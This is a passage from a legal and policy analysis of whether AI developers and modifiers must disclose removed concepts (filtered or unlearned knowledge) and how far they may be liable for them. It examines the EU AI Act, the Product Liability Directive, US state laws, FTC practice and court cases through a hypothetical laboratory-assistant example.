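6 × 8,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is 500,000 times below the threshold. The third party would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Some unlearning methods also run a copy of the original model for comparison, but the added computation makes no practical difference.

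A modifier that does not know and cannot estimate how much computation was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, this is a third of 10²³ operations, and the removal would still be about 70,000 times too small to count. Restoring a concept is just as unlikely to count. Retraining the laboratory model on 300 million tokens, the amount used against the *Deep Ignorance* filters, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 17,000 times below the threshold.

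The amount of computation may be a poor guide to how much unlearning changes a model. The Commission chose it because a modification that uses a lot of computation can be expected to change a model significantly, but a smaller one might too. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, some unlearning badly damaged a model's general abilities, which a firm relying on the model would call a significant change in capabilities.

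The guidelines support this reading. They describe the threshold as indicative and provide for case-by-case assessment. They also cite general EU product guidance, under which a product may count as new after important changes "aiming to modify its original performance", and concept removal has that aim.

But the European Commission treats the threshold much more like a fixed line in its answers to common questions. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. It presents this as a way to spare most developers the burden. A third party that removed a concept could therefore expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider. A court could still decide otherwise, most plausibly if the removal had wrecked the model's general abilities and the modifier sold the result as a general-purpose model.

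If the third party did become a provider, its documentation would have to cover only its own modification. The Act would then require something very like a removal statement from the person who knows most about the removal. In practice, removing a concept takes too little computation to make the third party a provider, and the open-source exemption might also remove the duty if the third party published the altered model under a free licence.

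### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 53, the systemic-risk duties, or Annexes XI and XII. The amendments affect concept removal in other ways.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers any system made for that purpose. It also covers one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification", if its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The preamble to the amendments lists data cleaning as one possible measure. Under the preamble, a measure is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents or sufficiently reduces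 such output. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

A developer of image models may now need concept removal, or something as effective, to sell its product lawfully. The ban gives downstream developers a strong reason to ask about the removal, because they can be responsible for the systems they build, but it does not require anyone to describe the removal to others. The publisher that sells an illustration tool to schools might rely on an upstream erasure that its own fine-tuning has undone. Nobody has yet decided whether the brief fine-tuning that can bring back an erased concept is a "significant technical modification". That question would matter less to the publisher, because it would be selling the model already altered.

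The amendments also strengthened disclosure to people who build high-risk AI systems, which face stricter rules. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, its original provider must tell them about "known limitations and failure modes". A deliberately removed subject would be a known limitation. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and bare model weights may not count as a system.

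Another amended provision, which expressly covers AI models, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give. Free, open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If the laboratory assistant counted as a diagnostic device that needs an outside assessment before sale, the firm would need a written agreement with the base model's developer and could use it to obtain a full removal statement. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that thousands of firms download without contacting anyone. The rule also will not apply for some time, because the amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those connected with regulated products such as medical devices.

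### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks or recall models, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

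Some of these powers are more useful than others for open-weight models. A recall would stop the official distribution but leave existing copies in use. The Commission hardly needs its powers to test weights that anyone can download. The power to demand information matters most for concept removal, because it would let the Commission obtain the filter, the internal test results and any unfiltered comparison model, which outsiders cannot reconstruct.

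Downstream providers can also complain to the AI Office about an infringement, giving their reasons. The laboratory firm could do so if a non-exempt developer left the filter out of its documentation. The firm might wait some time for a result. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

Under the guidelines, providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn anything where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. They must then disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and training summary, which may mean stating publicly that they did not make a model unlearn something. Providers have no matching duty to tell the public when they do make a model unlearn something.

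### California

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, comes closer than any other US law to requiring developers to disclose filtering. Developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including whether they carried out any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets and for what purpose. The law covers free and paid systems released since 2022, with no exemption for small developers or open-source models.

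A developer who filtered out virology has to answer yes, and an honest account of the purpose would mention preventing misuse. But a high-level summary need not name the subject. Readers would learn little from an answer like the one in Inkling's documentation, that processing "may include" filtering for safety, and a regulator could reasonably object that "may" does not answer the question. The law does not cover the side effects of removing a concept or whether the concept can be recovered.

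AB 2013 also applies to people who modify models, regardless of how much computation they use. It defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, and a substantial modification as one that materially changes the system's functions or performance, including through fine-tuning. Unlearning that removes a whole subject seems to meet this definition. A third party that does this would have to describe the data it used, which would often reveal the subject, but would not have to explain that it used the data to make the model forget.

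The laboratory assistant may fall outside AB 2013 because it is not meant for the general public. The law also excludes a hospital's medical staff from its definition of the public, although laboratory technicians may not count as medical staff.

The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general rules against unfair business practices. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces speech and threatens trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case.

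California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risk from the largest models. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the number used to train the laboratory model. Before releasing such a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, the languages and types of output it supports, and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

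A large developer that relies on filtering to prevent biological misuse would probably have to discuss it in these documents, but could redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The documents need not mention lost knowledge of routine diagnosis, because that is not a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a covered model, except for mistakes made in good faith. A developer that claimed to have permanently removed weapons knowledge, after easily restoring it in its own tests, could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

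### New York, Colorado and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor signed it in December 2025, the legislature amended it to follow SB 53 closely, so it also concerns large developers and catastrophic risk. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, faster than SB 53 does, but adds no duty to describe removed concepts or the side effects of removing them.

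Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The original would have required developers of high-risk systems to give customers information about training data and known limitations. The legislature first postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 passed a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or health care. Developers must give businesses that use these tools documentation that includes known limitations.

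That wording could cover the removal of a concept. If a lender's screening tool used a model that could no longer read certain kinds of financial record, the tool's developer would have to pass on what it knew about that limitation. But an assistant that answers technicians' questions about tests probably doesn't influence the kind of decisions the law covers, and a developer who publishes a model for general use may not count as the developer of a tool that uses it.

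Federal law could override these state rules. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced in the House in September 2025, would bar states for five years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI, which would put AB 2013, SB 53 and the RAISE Act at risk. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state rules stand unless Congress or a court blocks them. Congress could replace them with a national disclosure rule, which would be simpler for developers to follow, but if it only blocked state laws, nothing would replace AB 2013's question about data cleaning.

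### China

TC260, the Chinese standards committee on cybersecurity, addresses open models directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the committee's plans as a sign of growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework calls on model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and inform users of the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues attribute this to version 2.0 in their text, but their citation is to version 3.0, which TC260 published in September 2026.

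The framework is guidance and carries no fines. It concerns risks, and a developer might think that removing dangerous knowledge leaves less risk to report. A removal statement would fit the guidance better if developers understood "risks" to include wrong answers about the removed subject and the chance that fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability. The idea that a download comes with security responsibilities is helpful, since people who fine-tune a model need to know about the removal to check whether the concept has returned.

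China also expects developers to filter. Under TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services, which later became the basis of a national standard, providers must not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. These categories include political content, so the filter may remove history as well as instructions for crime. Providers must also tell users about a service's limitations. But the requirements apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not oblige a developer to list the filtered subjects for people who download the weights elsewhere, such as a foreign textbook company that fine-tunes the model.

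### Who the rules reach

In the table, a large developer has trained a leading general-purpose model, and a small developer has trained a modest one from scratch as part of its business. The third party has only removed a concept from someone else's model.

| Rule | Large developer | Small developer | Third party that only performs a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation for the AI Office and downstream providers | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Usually only above 10²³ operations, with the same exemption | Almost certainly not, given the one-third threshold |
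| EU copyright policy and training summary | Yes, even if exempt from the documentation | Usually only above 10²³ operations, even if exempt | Almost certainly not |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Above 10²⁵ operations or if designated | Only if designated | Almost certainly not |
| EU ban on certain sexual-image systems, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, if it supplies such a system | Yes, if it supplies such a system | Yes, if it supplies such a system |
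| California AB 2013 | Yes | Yes, for systems the public can use | Probably, if the removal materially changes a system for public use |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if it meets similar size limits | No | No |
| Colorado's replacement law, from January 2027 | Only for tools that influence important decisions | Only for such tools | Only if it supplies such a tool |
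| TC260 framework | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only |

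## Liability for what was not disclosed

Fines for poor documentation do not compensate anyone who is harmed. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports this objection from Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament. To be compensated, the patient whose HIV infection was missed partly because of the laboratory assistant would need to bring a liability claim.

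A developer that has removed a concept can harm people who rely on its documentation and need an ability the model has lost if it doesn't disclose a gap or side effect it knows of. It can also harm people who count on the ability being gone if it overstates the removal, for example by advertising that an image generator "cannot produce" nudity when a little fine-tuning brings it back.

### Which claims fit which failure

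The table gives the main legal theories in simplified form. Details vary between countries, and an injured person usually pleads several at once.

| Theory | What the claimant must show | Silence about a known gap | Overstated removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | The product was less safe than people may expect, even if its maker was careful | Fits if the gap makes an expected use dangerous | Fits if the claim raised expectations of safety |
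| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable danger | Closest fit | Fits if nobody warned that the ability could return |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care caused foreseeable harm | Fits, since a warning costs little | Fits if the developer tested carelessly |
| Misrepresentation | Someone relied on a false statement, whether careless or deliberate | Only if the silence made another statement misleading | Closest fit |
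| Breach of warranty | The product did not match a promise that the seller made or the law implied | Weak, because licences disclaim implied promises | Fits a specific factual promise to a buyer |
| Deceptive trade practice | A business misled customers about something that mattered to their choice | Fits half-truths better than complete silence | Close fit, and a regulator can act before anyone is hurt |

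Omitting a fact can amount to misrepresentation when it makes the disclosed facts misleading. Suppose the base model's card recommends it for clinical laboratories and reports excellent results in blood chemistry, but does not mention the virology filter. The card is misleading even though every sentence in it is true. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school districts had praised a former employee in references without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. The districts had no duty to write references, but California's Supreme Court held that anyone who writes one must not mislead readers where this creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model card.

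Under any of these theories, the patient must also show that the failure caused the harm. The patient already had the virus when the technician asked the question, so the harm comes from the delay, which could mean later treatment, worse health or a partner infected in the meantime. To hold the developer liable for failing to warn, the patient would also have to show that the filter caused the wrong answer and that a warning would have led someone to act differently.

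### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took care. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products are still governed by a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. If a firm sells an assistant in 2027 that it built on a model released in 2025, the new directive covers the assistant, but the model's developer could argue that the 1985 directive governs the model.

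The new Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Its preamble adds that information is not a product, so a defendant could argue that wrong information, rather than a product, harmed the patient. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient could reply that the assistant generated its answer by running, and that the preamble says software can cause damage "through its execution". This seems the better argument, since otherwise the rules would exclude much of what AI systems do. It is weaker against a developer that published only weights, because a court might regard them as a mere digital file.

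Only natural persons, or those acting on their behalf or taking over their rights, can claim. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The patient and an infected partner could therefore claim. The hospital could not recover its own costs, and neither could the textbook company whose history model left out a government's killings. Pure financial loss and invasion of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture would need to show medically recognised psychological harm or claim under another law.

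The claimant normally has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer limit could matter for HIV, which can cause few symptoms for years.

### What makes a model defective

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Performing badly at a task does not by itself make it defective. A general-purpose model that can answer few virology questions might be a poor choice for a hospital without being unsafe in the legal sense.

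The court considers factors including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. These factors weigh heavily against the firm, because it sold the assistant to answer laboratory staff's questions and a wrong answer about a test can foreseeably delay treatment. They weigh less heavily against the base model's developer, unless it recommended clinical use in the model card. Presentation also matters when a company overstates how fully it removed a concept. If a company promises that its illustration tool for schools cannot draw nudity, parents may expect the tool to be safer than an ordinary image generator.

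A removal statement can influence this assessment, but it does not guarantee protection from liability. The preamble rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A statement that a base model lacks virology might persuade a court that viral diagnostics is not an expected use, particularly since the model has many other uses. The same statement in the assistant's manual would help the firm less if the product still answers questions about viruses confidently.

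A developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that it removed virology for good reasons. The Directive does provide a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A developer whose image model misdraws anatomy might invoke the new EU ban on systems that generate certain sexual images. It would have to show that the law required this particular damage, but the ban lets companies choose their own safeguards.

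### Component makers and people who modify models

A base model built into another product is a component. If a defect in it makes the whole product defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either the firm or the base model's developer, and whoever pays can seek a share from the other under national law. A component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. The laboratory model's developer would argue that the firm caused the problem by choosing a general model for viral tests and never checking it.

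Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market or into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Unlike the AI Act's one-third threshold, this test does not depend on how much compute the modification uses, so removing a model's knowledge of virology could meet it.

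Two details of the Directive make the position of open-weight developers uncertain. First, these developers generally expect others to modify their models, and may have listed unlearning and fine-tuning in their risk assessments. A modifier could then argue that its change was foreseen and so was not substantial, though a firm that sells the modified model under its own name is a manufacturer anyway. Second, a manufacturer keeps "control" over modifications it authorises, and Apache 2.0 authorises anyone to modify the model. Under the preamble, making a change technically possible, or merely not prohibiting it, is not consent to integration, but an express licence goes further than either.

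If an erased ability returns after fine-tuning, the upstream developer would normally have a defence that the defect arose after release. It might lose that defence if the fine-tuning was within its control. A claimant could also argue that the defect existed at release, because ordinary fine-tuning could undo the erasure.

A modifier has a separate defence if the defect lies in a part that its modification did not affect. This defence works well for someone who rebuilds a car and leaves in a faulty original brake. The laboratory firm would find it harder to use because the model's knowledge of virology isn't held in a separate part. Comparing the firm's product with the downloaded model could at least show that the gap was there before the firm modified the model.

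### Free models outside commercial activity

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity. A student who publishes an unlearned model with a workshop paper is probably exempt, assuming that weights published without training data or code count as open-source software. A company's release can be commercial even if the download is free, for instance if the company supplies the model in exchange for personal data that it uses for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

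Many companies fall between these cases because they give away weights to attract customers to their paid services. A court might look for guidance in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on software security. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) quotes that law's preamble, under which supplying open-source software should not count as commercial if its manufacturer does not monetise it. It remains unclear whether attracting customers to another product is monetisation, or whether a court would apply the same idea to liability.

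The exclusion does not protect a firm that builds the free model into a commercial product, so the firm can be liable for defects in a component whose developer is exempt. If the laboratory model came from an exempt developer, the firm of a dozen people might have to pay for the whole injury. The Directive also lets very small and small software makers agree with firms that use their components to waive any right to repayment from the software maker. A firm should want a removal statement before accepting such terms, because it may be taking on the cost of gaps someone else created.

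### Evidence and disclaimers

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The developer holds most of the evidence, so the Directive gives courts several ways to help:

- Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile documents that do not yet exist.
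- If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity.

The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but they might still spare the patient from commissioning an unfiltered model for comparison. The patient might only need to show that the assistant fails on viral tests, that its base model does too, and that the developer filtered out the relevant documents. The court can also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. It is doubtful that the AI Act's documentation duties are safety rules of this kind, since they mainly concern information.

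The "as is" terms in a licence do not weaken the patient's claim. Under the Directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit a manufacturer's liability towards an injured person. American courts generally reach a similar result for personal injuries from new products. The patient also never agreed to the licence. Disclaimers still affect how the companies divide the damages among themselves.

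### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive leaves other claims, including negligence, to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output or its failure to produce one. Both individuals and businesses could have used these rules.

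The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and on 22 October 2026 Parliament divided over reviving it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split within the coalition that supports the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that the public expects manufacturers to pay when a phone charger explodes and should expect the same of AI companies. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

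Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a more practical explanation in the debate. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Critics answer that victims would still struggle to prove fault and causation. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly, since the German conservative Axel Voss proposed liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime.

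The critics are right that better enforcement cannot close one gap. If the textbook company loses its contracts because of an undisclosed removal, the AI Act gives it no general right to compensation and the Product Liability Directive excludes its loss. It would need to bring a claim under national law, without the proposed help with evidence. For physical injuries, Kokalari's side can reasonably object that Europe has not yet tried the rules it has already adopted.

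### Whether AI software is a product in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from state courts, so it varies by state. Under the usual rule on failure to warn, a product is defective if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the lack of that warning made the product not reasonably safe. A negligence claim can also cover services, but strict product liability requires a product, and courts have long distinguished products from the ideas they contain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, although it suggested that faulty software might be one.

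The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

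By that reasoning, the patient should base the complaint more on the decision to remove virology and sell the model without a safeguard than on the wrong sentence the model produced. A defendant would reply that this is still a complaint about information, described differently. *Garcia* cannot resolve the point, because the ruling assumed that the mother's allegations were true and Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

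Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents the ruling as part of a trend in which courts look at a system's design and function. Companies still contest this approach. In lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also argued it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn.

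### Components and knowledgeable buyers

American courts usually hold a component maker liable if the component was itself defective, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A supplier of sound general-purpose parts does not have to investigate every product that might contain them.

*Garcia* shows what participation can look like. The court let the claim against Google as a component maker continue based on allegations that included Google building the underlying model, helping integrate its models into the app and supplying cloud infrastructure, according to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Google denied any role in designing the app or its components, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

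The laboratory model's developer had never heard of the hospital and did not help the firm, so the patient would have to argue that the base model was itself defective. The developer would compare the model to a sound part used in the wrong machine. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can look up the strength of a bolt, but the firm could not see that virology was missing from the model. This hidden gap is the patient's best argument for a duty to warn.

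Under the sophisticated-user doctrine, courts also excuse some suppliers from warning people who already know, or should know, of a danger. A related rule covers suppliers who deal with a knowledgeable intermediary. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier need not warn others itself if the buyer knew or should have known of the specific danger and the supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn them.

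Technical skill is therefore not enough. The laboratory firm's engineers know that language models make mistakes, but without disclosure they do not know that this one lacks knowledge of routine virology. A developer who plainly stated what had been removed would have a much better defence. Even then, it is unclear whether a developer can reasonably rely on strangers who download a model without reading its card.

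### False claims and the FTC

Negligent misrepresentation covers false statements made without reasonable care. For financial losses, courts usually limit the claim to people or groups the speaker meant to inform. When a careless statement leads to physical injury, they may also allow a claim by someone the speaker should have expected it to endanger. The patient might therefore have a claim without having read the model card, if the firm reasonably relied on it.

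The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even if no injured person brings a claim. It treats a commercial claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a facial-recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no gender or racial bias. The order in that case requires competent testing to support such claims. Saying that a concept has been "permanently removed" from a model, or that the model "cannot produce" it, raises the same problem, because no set of tests can support either claim.

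When a company says nothing about a danger, the FTC can treat its silence as an unfair practice. In the 1984 *International Harvester* case, a manufacturer knew that hot fuel could spray from its tractors but did not adequately warn their owners. The FTC held that the silence was unfair, not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Failing to disclose a dangerous gap in a model could meet this test, though the case would be harder than one about a false advertisement.

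The FTC may order a company to change its claims without obtaining compensation for the patient. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the agency's most common route for recovering money for consumers, leaving slower ones. States have their own laws on deceptive practices, and some let individuals sue. *Garcia* includes a claim under Florida's law, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

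### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish whether developers or deployers should pay. Several proposals would partly settle that question.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as in committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would treat anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer and make developers liable for failing to warn. A third party that uses unlearning to remove virology knowledge from someone else's model could therefore have a duty to warn.

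Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They could ask the court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The laboratory firm would probably be a developer because it fine-tuned the model, while the hospital would be a deployer.

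Other proposals are less directly useful to the patient. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and focuses on harm by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senators have also discussed requiring developers to take reasonable steps against harm and letting the commerce secretary request proof (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), which could remove some of the patient's claims if it extended to ordinary state liability law.

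### The laboratory example with nothing disclosed

If the base model's card does not mention filtering and the firm sells the assistant after the new EU rules take effect, the firm is the easiest defendant in the EU. It made a laboratory product that gave a dangerous answer to a routine question, and not knowing about the filter is no defence. The developer could also be liable if its release was commercial and a court finds the base model itself defective, though that finding is the most uncertain part of the claim.

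In the United States, the patient could argue that the firm was negligent in selling a laboratory product it had not tested on viral diagnostics. The claim against the developer would be that it knew of the gap and could easily have warned users. The developer would respond that it supplied a general component and could not foresee this use. That defense is less convincing if the model card promotes the model for medicine. In both places, the hospital may face a claim under medical negligence law if a competent laboratory would have checked the model's answer before acting on it.

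### The same example with a warning that the firm ignored

Suppose the card clearly states at the top that the developer removed virology, including routine material on diagnostic tests. The firm reads it, changes nothing and does not tell the hospital. The firm's position is much worse, because it knew of a specific danger and concealed it from the people who could have avoided the harm. An American jury might award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

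The developer has a good defence in the United States. It gave the warning required to answer a failure-to-warn claim, and a court may find it reasonable to expect a company selling laboratory software to pass the warning on. In the EU, the statement supports arguments that viral diagnostics was not an expected use and that the firm's design caused the defect. If a court nevertheless found the base model defective, the developer could not reduce the patient's compensation under the Directive by blaming the firm. It would have to recover the firm's share separately, which a company of a dozen people may be unable to pay.

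### The same example with a false claim of permanent removal

Suppose instead that the developer used unlearning to make the model reject questions about viruses. The developer promises in the model card that it has "permanently removed" virology and that the model cannot answer such questions. The firm relies on this and does not build a filter to send questions about viruses to a specialist. The firm's fine-tuning then partly reverses the unlearning. The assistant starts answering these questions again, often wrongly, and gives the technician the false reassurance about HIV.

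The developer now faces a much greater risk of liability than if it had described its tests accurately. Its promise could support claims for misrepresentation and breach of warranty, and the FTC could act against the advertising. The word "permanently" suggests that the removal will survive ordinary changes, which weakens any defense that the card described only the published weights and that the firm changed them. Published evidence that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning also makes it harder for the developer to call the failure unforeseeable.

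The firm is still exposed to liability, because it could have tested its finished product with a few questions about viruses. A court would have to decide whether the firm's reliance was reasonable. The licence could also limit what the firm recovers from the developer.

If a criminal retrains the model to help make a pathogen, American defendants would argue that someone else's crime broke the chain of causation, as OpenAI does in a different setting. Under the EU Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim still has to prove that the model was defective and helped cause the damage.

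### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer that investigates how well it removed a concept may create evidence against itself. If it is liable only for gaps it knows about, its lawyers might advise it not to investigate.

Suppose a test costs $20,000 and has a one-in-two chance of finding a serious gap. Disclosing the gap would cost $50,000 in lost business, while not disclosing it would carry a 2 per cent chance of a $10 million judgment, an expected cost of $200,000. If liability requires actual knowledge of the gap, a developer that does not test pays nothing. A developer that tests and discloses any gap it finds expects to pay $20,000 + 0.5 × $50,000 = $45,000, so not testing is cheaper.

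Testing becomes the less expensive choice if the developer is also liable for gaps it should have found. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of 0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000, more than twice the cost of testing and disclosing. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that disclosure prevents liability, which the EU rules do not guarantee.

Existing law already does this in part. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and to a duty to test their products. The AI LEAD Act would cover risks that a developer "knew or should have foreseen", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. The Product Liability Directive is stricter. Regardless of what it knew itself, a manufacturer can escape liability for an undiscovered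 defect only by proving that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed it, and some EU countries may remove even that defence.

This answers most of the worry for companies that remove a subject deliberately. They know where the gap is, so they would struggle to argue that they could not have discovered a failure on routine viral tests. It is less fair to expect a developer that removes deceptive behaviour to predict that its model will also stop following an instruction about commas. A court would have to decide how widely a reasonable developer should have searched for such failures, which should depend partly on the developer's resources and the uses it promotes.

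Developers in the United States still have some incentive to stay ignorant, because concealing a known danger can lead to punitive damages, while careless ignorance often does not. They may also fear that correcting a model card will look like an admission of fault, but US federal courts bar claimants from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. In the EU, releasing an update does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective. Neither rule keeps the original test results out of evidence, but both make it safer for developers to publish corrections.
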